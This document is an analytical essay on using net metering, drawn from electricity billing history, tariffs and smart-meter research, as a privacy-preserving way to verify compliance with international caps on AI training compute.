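# Net metering as a way to verify AI compute and data transfers

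## What net metering is and what AI verification needs

Net metering is a way of billing electricity customers who also generate some of their own power. Customers draw power from the grid when they run short and send power back when they have too much, and the utility charges them only for the difference over the billing period. The question here is whether an inspector could verify that an AI developer kept to a rule by seeing only a similar net figure, without learning anything about the underlying activity.

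Suppose an agreement caps a developer's computing at 10 million chip-hours per quarter, where one chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The developer rents chips from cloud companies when it is short of them and rents out its own when it has some to spare. At the end of the quarter, it reports only that it rented 6 million more chip-hours from others than it rented out. A verifier then has to decide whether the developer kept to the cap. The 6 million could mean 7 million in and 1 million out, or 60 million in and 54 million out, and it doesn't include the chips that the developer owns and used itself. Whether this matters depends on what exactly the cap limits, what else the verifier knows, and who measured the rentals.

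### Where net metering came from

Verzola (2015), in *Net Metering History & Logic*, traces the first net-metered connections to Massachusetts in 1979. The architect Steven Strong put solar panels on two projects there: a 270-unit apartment complex called Granite Place, with a system of only 5 kilowatts at peak, and a solar house in Carlisle that received money from the US Department of Energy. Strong told the Worcester Business Journal that the commission for the Carlisle house came in 1979, so the house may have started exporting power somewhat later. Nobody seems to have planned net metering as a policy, and Outside/In's *The Accidental History of Solar Power*, a public-radio account, calls it "something of a historical accident".

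Official rules came soon after. *Current Experience with Net Metering Programs* (Wan and Green, 1998) lists state programmes in Idaho from 1980, Arizona from 1981 and Massachusetts from 1982, and dates the first net metering law to Minnesota in 1983. The National Academies' *The Role of Net Metering in the Evolving Electricity System* (2023) starts its list with Massachusetts and Wisconsin in 1982 and omits Idaho and Arizona. Growth was slow at first, and thirteen years after its law Minnesota had 110 net metering customers, all but three with small wind turbines. According to the National Academies, 44 US jurisdictions had a net metering policy by the early 2010s, but the number fell to 30 by the end of 2022 as states moved to other tariffs.

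Net metering needs very little equipment. A conventional electromechanical meter runs forward while the customer draws power and backward while the customer exports it. At the end of the month the utility takes one reading and sends one bill. If the customer exported more power than they drew, the utility may buy the surplus, keep it without paying, or credit it against a later bill, depending on the programme. Wan and Green compare the arrangement to a bank, in which the customer deposits electricity at one time and withdraws it at another. Power exported on a windy night can offset power drawn on a still afternoon, provided that both fall within the same billing period.

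States liked net metering because it was simple. It used the existing meter, required no public money, and needed no supervision once it was running. Subtracting one flow from the other also destroys information, though that was not the purpose of the policy. Wan and Green record that some utilities objected to losing data on customers' actual load. If enough customers joined, a utility relying on meter readings alone might become worse at predicting peak demand. For an AI developer facing inspection, this loss of information would be the main attraction.

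AI verification differs from electricity billing in an important way, because a verifier who receives a net figure still has to infer from it what somebody did. The utility doesn't have to infer anything from the reading, since the tariff sets a price on the difference between the two flows and the utility can write the bill once it has that difference.

### What it takes to verify a rule on AI

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, which sit in a file that anyone with access can copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides a model's life into training (creating the model), fine-tuning (shaping its behaviour more precisely) and inference (using it to do work). All three run on specialised chips, and "compute" can mean either the chips or the work they do. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP,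 or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip-hours are easier to count than FLOP, but they don't show how much computation was done or what it was for. A busy chip performs far more operations in an hour than one that mostly waits for data, and an hour spent answering customers' questions counts the same as an hour spent training a new model.

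One much-discussed kind of rule caps the compute used in any single training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use an agreement with such a cap as their example, partly because the size of a run sometimes serves as a proxy for the resulting model's risk, and partly because lawmakers already use such thresholds. A meter seems best suited to checking limits of this kind.

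*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account of how to check such rules. It borrows two roles from computer security. The prover tries to show that it complied, whether or not it did. It may be a company, or a government answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier, a government body or a third party, does the checking. The paper focuses on large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. It leaves out smaller uses because policing them would mean intruding on much more ordinary hardware.

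Organisations that own or use large clusters of AI chips first declare what they own and what they used it for. The verifier then checks that these declarations are correct and complete. The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has long applied it to nuclear material. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work further into four subgoals, which are easiest to understand by considering how the developer in the opening case might cheat.

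- It might misdescribe a declared job, for instance by labelling a training run as customer inference. The verifier therefore has to check that declared uses really happened as declared (subgoal 1.A).
- It might describe the job honestly and hope that nobody notices that the rules forbid it. So the verifier must also test whether the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires (1.B).
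- It might run an extra job, and never declare it, on a cluster that the verifier knows about. Against this the verifier needs an account of everything that the known clusters did (2.A).
- It might use a cluster that the verifier has never heard of (2.B).

A prover who wants to cheat needs only one of these routes and will presumably pick the one least likely to be discovered. A whole regime is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, although Baker and colleagues note that small violations under several headings might add up to a large one. This limits what any single instrument can achieve, including a netted meter. Even a perfect meter at the boundary of a known data centre would not detect an unknown one.

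Not every rule calls for all four checks. If the agreement merely caps how many chips a party may own, the verifier can ignore what the chips are doing and look only for hidden clusters. If it requires the prover to do something, such as serving customers with the model it advertises and not a cheaper one, then checking that the declared work took place is enough. A limit on use is more demanding, because keeping to it means *not* having done something. Harack and colleagues describe the asymmetry: a state can show that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, whereas no demonstration shows that it lacks one. What helps is that computing power is finite. If the verifier knows how many chips there are and can match most of their time to permitted work, little is left over for anything else. (Compute accounting, the name for this approach, is a balance rather than a net figure.)

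The same consideration affects the choice of what to meter. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for compute because high-end AI chips have fairly specialised uses and take up a lot of room. Electricity also leaves a large footprint, but it has countless other uses, although the concentrated demand of a big AI data centre is unusual. Datasets and algorithms take up hardly any physical space, so copies of them are harder to track than a truckload of chips.

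### Evidence against secrecy

All of this requires the prover to hand over some of its most valuable information. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the declarations include model weights, training code, training data and records of use. Anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without having paid to train it. The records of use may contain patients' medical details or a government's classified material, which belong to customers who never agreed to an arms control agreement. Even totals can be sensitive, because a rival who learned how much computing a company bought last quarter, and how much it resold, could make a reasonable guess at the size of its next model or the health of its cloud business.

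The verifier wants details, because any that the prover withholds could hide a violation. Without them, it has to rely on the prover's word. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has wrecked or weakened agreements before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one of the main reasons they give is that inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. They add that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he was concerned that inspections would expose the apparatus that protected his regime.

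The tradeoff is worse the more the verifier learns beyond the point at issue. Harack and colleagues observe that a method that could demonstrate compliance without revealing anything else might face no tradeoff. This is the best argument for netting. A verifier who asks whether the developer stayed under the cap would get one number that bears on that question, and would not see the purchases, sales, customers or schedule.

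Most researchers have taken a different approach. Baker and colleagues would put a great deal of information into a secure computer that both sides trust, run the compliance tests there, and let very little out, in the strictest version only a yes or a no. The tests can then use details that people never see. Netting subtracts before any test is run, so no later test can recover what was removed. But netting is an old method that is easy to carry out, and anyone can understand it. It is worth considering because much of the more sophisticated machinery does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation would not be verifiable if states adopted them now, but would be after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart likewise expected most of the mechanisms they surveyed to need years of research before anyone could use them.

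An initial search found no published proposal to verify AI by net metering, that is, by giving an inspector only the difference between two flows of compute or data. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the field is young and someone may have proposed the idea under another name. The closest work is by Baker and colleagues, who describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors are the most similar to net metering because they include power meters in data centres. But those meters help estimate the total amount of computing, which the verifier then compares with the declared jobs, whereas a net meter would withhold that total. With no proposal to examine, the idea has to be judged on its parts and on systems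 that already do something similar.

### Three tests

A net figure has to meet several requirements, and meeting one can make it harder to meet another. For example, a developer who reported zero every quarter, whatever happened, would protect its secrets very well but provide no evidence. Three questions are therefore worth separating.

1. **Does the net figure settle the rule?** Once the verifier has the number, and assuming that it is accurate, there should be no history consistent with it in which the developer broke the limit. In the opening case this comes down to whether the cap applies to the difference, to everything that came in, or to all the computing the developer did, its own chips included.
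2. **Does it hide what it should hide?** The developer wants to protect its models, data, customers and plans. One number per quarter looks harmless enough, but the verifier will also have last quarter's number, and the one before that, along with whatever the press and the chip suppliers let slip.
3. **Can it be trusted?** A household's meter normally belongs to the utility, which has every reason to keep it honest, and the worst outcome is a wrong bill. In the AI case the prover may be a state that has decided to cheat, with engineers to spare and physical control of the building where the meter hangs.

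## How a netted meter turns two flows into one number

Net metering loses information at several points between the solar panel and the bill. Some losses are physical and can't be reversed. Others happen in the utility's accounts, where the original figures may survive for years. The difference matters to a developer who wants to keep its activity secret, and to an inspector who may need to see the figures behind a suspicious number.

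For example, say a household with solar panels and no battery starts August with no credit. During the month it uses 400 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and its panels generate 600 kWh. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. Both figures are gross, meaning nothing has been subtracted from them.

### Cancelling before the meter

Power from the roof reaches the household's own appliances first, and only what they can't use flows out to the grid. The National Academies' *Net Metering 101* (2023) describes the usual wiring. An inverter converts the panels' output to alternating current, which runs to the building's main breaker panel and supplies whatever is switched on there. The utility's meter sits between that panel and the grid. If c(t) is the household's consumption at a given moment and g(t) is what its panels generate, the meter measures only

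p(t) = c(t) − g(t)

If an oven draws 3 kilowatts and the panels supply 2, the meter registers 1 kilowatt coming in. It would register the same if the oven drew 1 kilowatt at night. Engineers call the panels' output behind-the-meter generation because it is produced on the customer's side and the meter never measures it separately.

Suppose that in August the household uses 200 kWh of its solar power at the moment the panels produce it. The other 200 kWh of its consumption comes from the grid, and the other 400 kWh of its generation goes out. Writing C for total consumption, G for total generation and D for the part used directly, imports (I) and exports (E) are

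I = C − D and E = G − D

So the meter understates consumption and generation by the same amount, and nobody can work out that amount from the meter alone. A utility that reads 200 kWh in and 400 kWh out can't distinguish this household from one that used 1,000 kWh and generated 1,200. A battery would make the meter understate both by even more. If the household stored 100 kWh of its afternoon surplus for the evenings, its imports would drop to 100 kWh and its exports to 300, ignoring battery losses, but the difference between them would still be 200 kWh.

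The utility or the solar provider may still know how much the panels generated. The National Academies note that one or the other usually monitors the inverter in some way. Anyone who knows that the panels generated 600 kWh and has both meter readings can work out that the household used 200 kWh directly and 400 kWh in all. Utilities sometimes want gross generation for reasons unrelated to the bill. *Grid-Connected Distributed Generation*, a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory guide by Zinaman, Aznar and colleagues, mentions network planning, progress towards clean energy targets, and checks on the output for which owners claim certificates.

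### One register or two

The meter adds up p(t) over time in one of two ways. The old electromechanical meter has a single register, which runs backward during exports. If the household's dial stood at 10,000 on the first of August, it stands at 9,800 at the end of the month. A modern bidirectional meter typically has two registers that only go up, one for imports and one for exports. In August, the import register advances by 200 and the export register by 400.

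From the old meter's two monthly readings, nobody can recover the 200 and the 400. An explanatory memorandum that the Dutch government sent to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Elektriciteitswet 1998 en de Wet belastingen op milieugrondslag* (2020), makes this point about what the Dutch call Ferraris meters: there is no way to establish whether a household fed power into the grid, or how much. (That is slightly too strong, since a dial that has fallen by 200 shows that at least 200 kWh went out. A dial that has risen is consistent with no exports at all.)

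How much information is lost also depends on how often someone reads the meter. A person who read the old dial every hour would recover most of both flows, because a household seldom imports and exports much within the same hour. Some electronic meters automatically store readings at regular intervals.

### Subtracting in the accounts

A two-register meter doesn't net anything over the month. The utility does that afterwards, by subtracting one reading from the other over the netting period, which is normally the billing month:

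N = I − E

Both registers are short by the same D, so D cancels and N also equals C − G. The net figure is therefore the same whichever meter the household has and however much of its own power it used directly.

If N is negative, the household has a surplus, and most programmes let it carry the surplus forward as a credit in kilowatt-hours. This is credit rollover. With an opening credit of B, the household pays for

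max(0, N − B)

and takes into the next month a new credit of

max(0, B − N)

where "max" means the larger of the two values, so that neither result can fall below zero. As the days shorten, the household generates less and uses more:

| kWh | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (G) | 600 | 400 | 250 |
| Consumption (C) | 400 | 450 | 500 |
| Used directly (D) | 200 | 150 | 100 |
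| Imports (I) | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Exports (E) | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Net (N) | −200 | 50 | 250 |
| Opening credit (B) | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Billed amount | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| New credit | 200 | 150 | 0 |

The household can see every row if it has an app for its inverter. A utility with a two-register meter and no access to the inverter sees the imports row and everything below it. A utility with the old meter sees only the last four rows. Someone who sees only the billed amounts gets 0, 0 and 100, and can't tell August, when the household had a surplus of 200 kWh, from September, when it was 50 kWh short.

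Bills usually show the credit balance, and anyone who knows it can recover the monthly net figure by taking the billed amount, subtracting the closing credit and adding the opening credit. For September, that is 0 − 150 + 200, or 50. Rollover therefore conceals the monthly net figure only from people who see the payment without the balance. The utility always knows the balance, because its billing department has to track the credit.

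Rollover also differs from a longer netting period because a credit can offset only later consumption. If the three months came in reverse order, the net figures would be 250, 50 and −200. The household would then pay for 300 kWh and finish with a credit of 200 kWh, although its total net consumption would still be 100 kWh. California's two older tariffs avoid this problem. According to *Net Energy Metering and Net Billing*, a summary of the rules by the state regulator, CPUC, they let both charges and credits roll over for twelve months, so the order of the months within that year doesn't matter.

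Zinaman and colleagues found that credits sometimes last indefinitely but more often expire, typically after twelve months or at the end of the calendar year. The household then either forfeits the remaining credits or receives a set rate for them, usually between nothing and the full retail price. California pays roughly 2 to 3 cents per kWh. If the example household's year closed at the end of September with 150 kWh of credit left, it would receive between $3.00 and $4.50, and in October it would pay for all 250 kWh instead of 100, even though the flows would be identical.

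Settlement can also change credits from earlier months. Under California's current tariff, households receive money credits for their exports during the year. If a household exported more than it used over the twelve months, PG&E, one of the state's large utilities, takes back the credits for the excess and may replace them with a payment at a different rate. This can leave the customer owing money. A utility that had kept only its final monthly bills would struggle to make this adjustment.

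### What other tariffs record

One net figure is enough for billing only when a kilowatt-hour costs the same in both directions. Suppose the utility charges a price r for each kilowatt-hour that comes in and pays s for each one that goes out. Leaving fixed charges aside, the bill is

rI − sE = r(I − E) + (r − s)E

If r and s are equal, the last term is zero and the utility needs only the difference between imports and exports. Regulators increasingly set s below r, and the bill then also depends on exports, so the utility needs a meter that records them separately.

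Under **net billing**, the household still uses its own power first, but the meter counts imports and exports separately from moment to moment, and the household can't bank kilowatt-hours. In August it pays the retail price for the 200 kWh it imports and receives the lower selling price for the 400 kWh it exports.

**Buy all, sell all** removes even the cancellation behind the meter. All the solar power goes to the grid through its own meter, and the household buys everything it uses. The two meters record the true gross figures of 600 kWh generated and 400 kWh used. But this depends on the wiring. Zinaman and colleagues warn that when the selling price is below the retail price, customers have a reason to wire their panels illegally into the house. If the household diverted 100 kWh, the meters would record 500 and 300 kWh. Each reading would be 100 kWh too low, but the difference would still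 be the correct 200 kWh.

**Time-of-use netting** subtracts exports from imports separately for each price period, so an off-peak export offsets only off-peak consumption. Suppose that in August the household imports 120 kWh and exports 50 kWh at peak times, and imports 80 kWh and exports 350 kWh off-peak. It then has a peak deficit of 70 kWh and an off-peak surplus of 270 kWh. A single monthly figure would show only the overall surplus of 200 kWh, and not that the household drew more from the grid than it supplied when power was most expensive.

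| Arrangement | What the utility needs for the August bill (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Net metering | −200 |
| Time-of-use netting | +70 at peak, −270 off-peak |
| Net billing | 200 in, 400 out |
| Buy all, sell all | 400 used, 600 generated |

A scheme's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. Zinaman and colleagues reported in 2017 that Denmark used "net energy metering" for a scheme that netted each hour separately and then turned any surplus into money, and that Australia used "feed-in tariff" for both net billing and buy-all, sell-all schemes.

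A single customer can have several netting periods at once. Californian customers pay small charges towards public programmes, such as helping low-income households and decommissioning nuclear plants. Under the state's first net metering tariff, from 1996, the utility calculates these charges on net consumption over the year. Under the second, from 2016, it calculates them on net consumption in each hour for homes and each 15 minutes for businesses. Under net billing, which has applied to new customers since 15 April 2023, it calculates them on all imports.

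For these charges, a household that imports 2 kWh one evening and exports 2 kWh at noon the next day has used nothing under the 1996 rules and 2 kWh under the later ones. If it imports 1 kWh and exports 1 kWh within the same hour, only net billing counts the import. California has shortened the netting period for these charges from a year to an hour, and then ended netting for them.

### Why Michigan stopped netting

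Michigan's regulator has given the fullest account of what netting hides. Two 2016 state laws required it to phase out net metering (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2019), and on 18 April 2018 it adopted a replacement that charges for inflow and credits outflow separately. Customers pay the retail price for all the power they draw. Canary Media reported that they receive a credit in the next billing period for the power they send back, at the utility's avoided cost, which is what the utility would otherwise have spent to get that power. This is net billing in the terms used above. It resembles an older American arrangement called "net purchase and sale", which uses two one-way meters, according to *Metering and Rate Arrangements for Grid-Connected Systems*, an archived US government guide.

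The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Report on the MPSC Staff Study* (2018) sets out the reasons. State law required each class of customer to pay for its "fair and equitable use of the grid", and the commission's staff argued that inflow is the right measure of that use. They wrote that any netting, however short the interval, "obfuscates the true level of electric grid use". Over three months, the example household imports 900 kWh and exports 800, for a net figure of 100. A neighbour without panels who imports 100 kWh has the same net figure but has relied on the grid far less.

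The staff considered keeping net metering and adding a fixed charge for the use it missed. They advised against this partly because net metering programmes generally hadn't collected the two-way data needed to calculate the charge. Netting had developed around analogue meters, which didn't record the two flows separately.

They also calculated that, for homes whose net consumption was zero, the new method would add about $16.50 to the average monthly bill, or $198 a year, if the utility paid 10 cents per kWh for exports. Under net metering, these households would have paid nothing for energy, however much power they imported and exported.

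Customers who enrolled before the change may keep net metering for ten years, so for a while two neighbours with identical smart meters can receive quite different bills, one calculated from the difference between inflow and outflow and the other from both readings. The commercial site EnergyBot's *Net Metering in Michigan* lists the inflow and outflow method as still in effect.

### The last weeks of Dutch netting

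The Netherlands still nets over a whole year under its *salderingsregeling*, which ends on 31 December 2026. The supplier subtracts the electricity a household fed into the grid (E) from the electricity it drew (I). The household pays for max(0, I − E), and the supplier pays "reasonable compensation" for any surplus. Because the netting period is a year, summer exports can offset winter consumption without monthly rollover.

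The government first tried to end the scheme gradually. The Tweede Kamer memorandum of 2020 gives the example of a household that draws 3,500 kWh and feeds in 1,500. Full netting leaves 2,000 kWh to pay for. In the first year of the planned phase-out, only 91% of the exports would have counted, leaving 2,135 kWh. Even this small change would have required meters with two registers, because the difference alone isn't enough to calculate 91% of the exports.

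The upper house rejected that bill on 13 February 2024. The governing parties then agreed to end netting in one step on 1 January 2027, according to the memorandum to the new bill, Rijksoverheid's *Memorie van toelichting* (2024). The Dutch enterprise agency (RVO) confirms the date in *Netting scheme for solar panels ends per 2027* and says the aim is to encourage people to use more of their own solar power, which would relieve the grid. The date had not changed by mid-November, when van der Ceelen (2026) reported in *Bijna helft zonnepaneelbezitters zou nu andere keuze maken* that nearly half of panel owners would not have bought panels if they had known netting would end.

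From January, households will pay the full tariff, including taxes, on all the electricity they draw from the grid, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe afschaffing salderingsregeling huurders en sportclubs in de problemen brengt* (2026). IEA's *Solar PV net-metering and feed-in remuneration for small consumers* states that until 2030, suppliers must pay households at least half of the pre-tax supply tariff for exports. The household in the memorandum will pay for 3,500 kWh instead of 2,000, and its supplier will pay it separately for the 1,500 kWh it exports.

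The government had to get Ferraris meters replaced as well as change the law, because a household with one would have gone on netting even after the law changed. The 2020 memorandum acknowledged that nothing could prevent this while the old meter was in place. Since 1 January 2026, every small connection has been required to have a smart or digital meter. Staatscourant (2025), the official gazette, describes grid operators' duty to give the minister data so that inspectors can enforce this rule.

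IamExpat's *Dutch households that fail to switch to smart energy meters face fines* reports that households that refuse to switch face penalties of €550 at a time if they have solar panels and €100 if they don't. The inspectorate bases the amounts on what a household could gain by delaying, and a household with panels can gain more from keeping a meter that runs backwards.

### Who can read the registers

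For most Dutch solar households, then, netting was already a bookkeeping step. The government expected about 80% of small consumers to have two-register meters by the start of 2021, six years before netting was to end. These meters recorded gross imports and exports separately, but the bill did not use the separate readings. Zonnefabriek's *End of exercise for the reversing meter* (2026), from a Dutch solar vendor, says they hardly mattered as long as the supplier had to charge only for the difference.

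Secrecy in such a system depends on who can read the registers. With a smart meter, the grid operator can read both remotely. A Dutch household that refused a smart meter could have a digital meter without a remote connection, which also records both directions but has to be read on the premises. A Ferraris meter doesn't record the two directions separately, though it can produce the same net figure as the other two.

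An AI developer that reported only net chip-hours would face the same choice of instrument. If its systems kept both registers, a leak, a court order or a later agreement could expose the gross figures, but the inspector could send an auditor to repeat the subtraction. An instrument built like the Ferraris meter would store only the net figure, so there would be no gross figures to expose, but the inspector would have no record to check the net figure against.

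## What a net figure hides and what it still reveals

An inspector who receives only a net figure can still infer something about the flows behind it. Some of this follows from arithmetic alone, whatever the developer does. The rest depends on what else the inspector, or a rival, knows. Research on household electricity meters suggests that even a little outside knowledge can help a great deal.

### Adding the same amount to both sides

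Write x for the gross flow in over a netting period, y for the gross flow out, and n for the net flow:

n = x − y

Adding any amount k to both flows leaves the net flow unchanged:

(x + k) − (y + k) = x − y = n

In the opening case, the developer rents 7 million chip-hours in and 1 million out, and reports a net 6 million. If it adds 53 million to each flow, it rents 60 million in and 54 million out, and still reports a net 6 million. Nobody can find the added amount, k, from the net figure, n, because n is the same for every k. *Behind-the-Meter Photovoltaic Visibility from Net Smart Meters* (Zheng and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about rooftop solar, where infinitely many combinations of consumption and generation fit any one net reading.

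The net figure sets a minimum for one of the gross flows. Neither flow can be negative, so x must be at least n when n is positive, and y must be at least −n when n is negative. The report of 6 million therefore proves that the developer rented at least 6 million chip-hours from others. If the agreement capped such rentals at 5 million, the report would prove a breach. If the cap were 10 million, the report would not show whether the developer complied, since the true amount could be 6 million or 60 million. A net figure alone can prove that a developer exceeded a cap on a gross flow, but it can't prove compliance. If the cap applies to the net flow itself, an accurate net figure is enough to determine whether the developer complied.

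### What known capacities add

Real flows have limits. Suppose the verifier knows that at most X could have come in during the period and that at most Y could have gone out. The inflow can't exceed X. It also equals the outflow plus n, so it can't exceed Y + n. Combining these two limits with the minimum gives

max(0, n) ≤ x ≤ min(X, Y + n)

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. The outflow is then x − n.

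Suppose the developer could have rented at most 20 million chip-hours from others during the quarter. It could have rented out at most 9 million, because it owned no more than that. If the net figure is 6 million, the developer rented between 6 million and 15 million from others. The verifier can now confirm that the developer kept to a cap of 15 million, which was impossible from the net figure alone, but it still can't confirm that the developer kept to a cap of 10 million.

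Much of this assurance comes from the capacities. If nobody could have supplied the developer with more than 10 million chip-hours, the verifier would know without any report that the developer had kept to a cap of 10 million. If the developer had no chips to rent out, Y would be zero and the net figure would equal the gross inflow. A net figure is therefore most useful to the verifier when very little compute can flow in one of the two directions, but it then hides very little.

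Balanced trade is the hardest case. When n is zero, the inflow can be anything from zero to the smaller of X and Y, which is 9 million chip-hours here. A developer that rented nothing would file the same report as one that rented 9 million in each direction.

The capacities also have to be real limits. If the developer can sublet chips that it has rented, it can rent out more than it owns, and the outflow can exceed 9 million. The verifier would then need another basis for Y, which somebody would also have to check.

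### A longer period hides more

The longer the period a net figure covers, the more traffic it can hide. A connection that can carry 25 units a day in each direction can carry 750 each way in a 30-day month and 9,125 in a year. If the net figure for either period is zero, up to that much may have passed each way.

Suppose the net flow is +10 units on 15 days of the month and −10 on the other 15. The monthly figure is 0, but daily figures would show that at least 150 units came in and at least 150 went out. If the flow never went both ways on the same day, exactly 150 units passed in each direction.

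If both flows can occur on the same day, the verifier must apply the capacity bound to each day separately. The inflow was between 10 and 25 units on a day with a net flow of +10, and between 0 and 15 units on a day with a net flow of −10. The total inflow for the month is therefore between 150 and 600 units.

Weekly figures reveal less than daily ones, but how much less depends on the order of the days. The table gives the range of possible inflows for two orders, treating the last two days of the month as a short week.

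| Figures the verifier receives | All positive days first | Positive and negative days alternate |
|---|---|---|
| One for the month | 0 to 750 | 0 to 750 |
| One for each week | 140 to 610 | 20 to 730 |
| One for each day | 150 to 600 | 150 to 600 |

If all the positive days come first, flows cancel only in the week when the direction changes, and the verifier can prove that 140 units came in. If the days alternate, nearly everything cancels within the week, and the verifier can prove only 20 units. A developer that knows when each netting period begins and ends could schedule its flows to cancel within it.

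Shorter periods never leave the verifier worse off, because it can add up their figures to get those for longer periods. But shorter periods don't always help. If 25 units come in and 15 go out steadily over the same day, the two flows also overlap in every hour, so hourly figures would not narrow the monthly range of 150 to 600.

Frequent readings work better for a household's electricity than for a developer's compute. Power crosses the household's connection in only one direction at a time, but a developer can rent chips from one company while renting out other chips to another.

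### Credits and annual settlement

Credit rollover can make a heavy quarter look like an idle one. Suppose the verifier sees only what remains after credits, like someone who sees a household's billed electricity but not its credit balance. In the first quarter, a developer rents out 8 million more chip-hours than it rents from others, and earns a credit for the difference. In the third quarter, it rents 8 million more from others than it rents out, but the credit cancels this, so its report shows zero in both quarters.

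Rollover works only if the surplus comes first, but under annual settlement, as in the Dutch scheme, a deficit in February can wait for a surplus in November. If the verifier sees nothing before the settlement, an excess from the first days of the year stays hidden for almost twelve months. If the developer has offset it by then, it never appears at all. (Companies that match their electricity use with purchases of clean power once a year rely on the same kind of offsetting.)

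This delay would matter more to an AI verifier than to a utility, which can collect a late payment with little harm done. A forbidden training run that took several months could start and finish between two annual settlements. By the time the verifier learned of the run, it would be too late to undo it, because the developer would have the weights and could have copied them.

### Recovering solar output from net readings

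A verifier who knows only the net figure and the capacities can't tell which values in the range are more likely. In practice, some combinations of flows are much more likely than others. Utilities use this to estimate how much power their customers' solar panels produce, by splitting a series of net readings into consumption and generation. Engineers call this behind-the-meter solar disaggregation.

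*SunDance* (Chen and Irwin, 2017) describes a program that does this from hourly net readings, the building's location and weather records. The program relies on being able to predict how much sunlight reaches a given place at a given hour under a clear sky, and it works in four steps.

1. The program takes the building's lowest consumption at night, when the panels produce nothing, as a constant background and removes it from the readings.
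2. It looks for the panel size, tilt and direction whose clear-sky output would fit most tightly above the net exports. A single sunny hour when the building uses little power can largely determine this curve.
3. It lowers the curve to allow for clouds and other weather, using a model trained on other sites.
4. It subtracts the estimated solar output from the net readings, which leaves the consumption.

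Chen and Irwin tested the program on a year of data from 100 buildings. For net-zero buildings, which generate as much electricity as they use, its hourly solar estimates were off by about 22% on average, and by about 17% between 11 am and 3 pm. The annual net figure for such a building is zero however much it generates and uses, but the program could estimate both amounts from the hourly net figures. It did almost as well as a version trained on a full year of each building's separate solar readings.

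The method also needed little past data. From two days of one house's net readings, it estimated the solar panels' tilt at 36 degrees and their direction at 185 degrees, when the true values were 35 and 190. Chen and Irwin warn that someone might even be able to locate an anonymous building from its net readings, because the pattern of sunlight depends on location.

Besides setting a background level, night-time readings can help estimate how much power a household's solar panels generate. Bu, Dehghanpour and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Customer-level Behind-the-Meter PV Generation*, found that among 480 households without panels, those that used a lot of power at night also tended to use a lot by day. For a household with panels, the night readings show true consumption and can therefore be used to estimate daytime consumption. If the meter recorded much less than that estimate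 by day, the panels probably supplied the difference. The researchers then spread each month's estimated generation over the hours by comparing it with the output of known panels facing east, south and west.

Bu and colleagues tested this on 237 households with solar panels, using hourly net readings they had built from separate records of demand and generation. The average error was 10.2% for solar output and 9.64% for demand. These percentages aren't comparable with Chen and Irwin's, because Bu and colleagues divided each error by the household's average. Chen and Irwin divided it by the actual output in that hour, so small errors around sunrise, when output is low, count heavily.

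With this method, longer totals may not always be safer for the customer. The correlation between night and day consumption rose from 0.56 for hourly data to 0.77 for daily, 0.89 for weekly and 0.91 for monthly. Random variation averages out over a month, which makes the household's habits easier to see. However, the method needs separate totals for day and night, which a single monthly figure wouldn't provide.

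Zheng and Wang studied how much a household's past gross figures help in interpreting its net readings. They used half-hourly data from 299 homes around Sydney to train six kinds of neural network to estimate solar output from net readings, sunlight and temperature. The best network's average daytime error was 0.104 kilowatts for homes whose earlier solar readings were in the training data, and 0.185 kilowatts over the same six months for homes that were not in the training data. When they applied the Sydney networks to homes in Austin, Texas, the errors were above 0.5 kilowatts. Further training on the separate readings of just five Austin homes reduced these errors by 28% to 36%.

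For an AI developer, this suggests that an audit or a leak might do lasting damage, because somebody who saw the gross flows for one year could use them to interpret the net figures for later years. The comparison is limited, though, because these methods depend heavily on sunlight, and chip rentals have no equivalent of a clear-sky curve. A household can also make its readings harder to interpret by installing a battery, which smooths out some of the fluctuations the methods use.

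Outsiders may not need any such method if they can learn about one of the flows directly. Since x = n + y, anyone who knows the published net figure and one gross flow can calculate the other. Someone who can see the panels on a roof and look up the month's weather can estimate the household's generation, then add it to the monthly net figure to estimate consumption. Similarly, a rival that learned from a developer's customers how many chip-hours they had rented could add this to the published net figure to find how many the developer had rented from others.

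### Appliances and other household secrets

A household's total consumption raises a similar problem, although it is a sum of many appliances' use instead of a difference between two flows. Many combinations of appliance use can produce the same total, and researchers have tested more directly how the length of the metering interval affects what can be inferred from it.

*Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 methods for telling whether a particular appliance had been in use. It tested them on 13 detection tasks, using five datasets from Britain, Ireland and France, and scored each method on a scale where 1 is perfect. Moving from one-minute to half-hourly readings lowered the average score by almost 0.1 and the best method's score by 0.15.

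The loss was greatest for appliances that run briefly. For kettles, the best method scored 0.2 lower with half-hourly readings than with one-minute readings. Water heaters, which run for hours, were still easy to find in half-hourly data, and the best method scored 0.84 on one of the French datasets. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) cites a study in which detection became much less reliable once readings were too far apart relative to how long an appliance stayed on.

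If the same holds for computing, longer intervals would hide short jobs well but long ones poorly. A training run that lasts for months is more like the water heater than the kettle. This would suit a verifier looking for large training runs but worry a developer whose long runs are legal and commercially sensitive.

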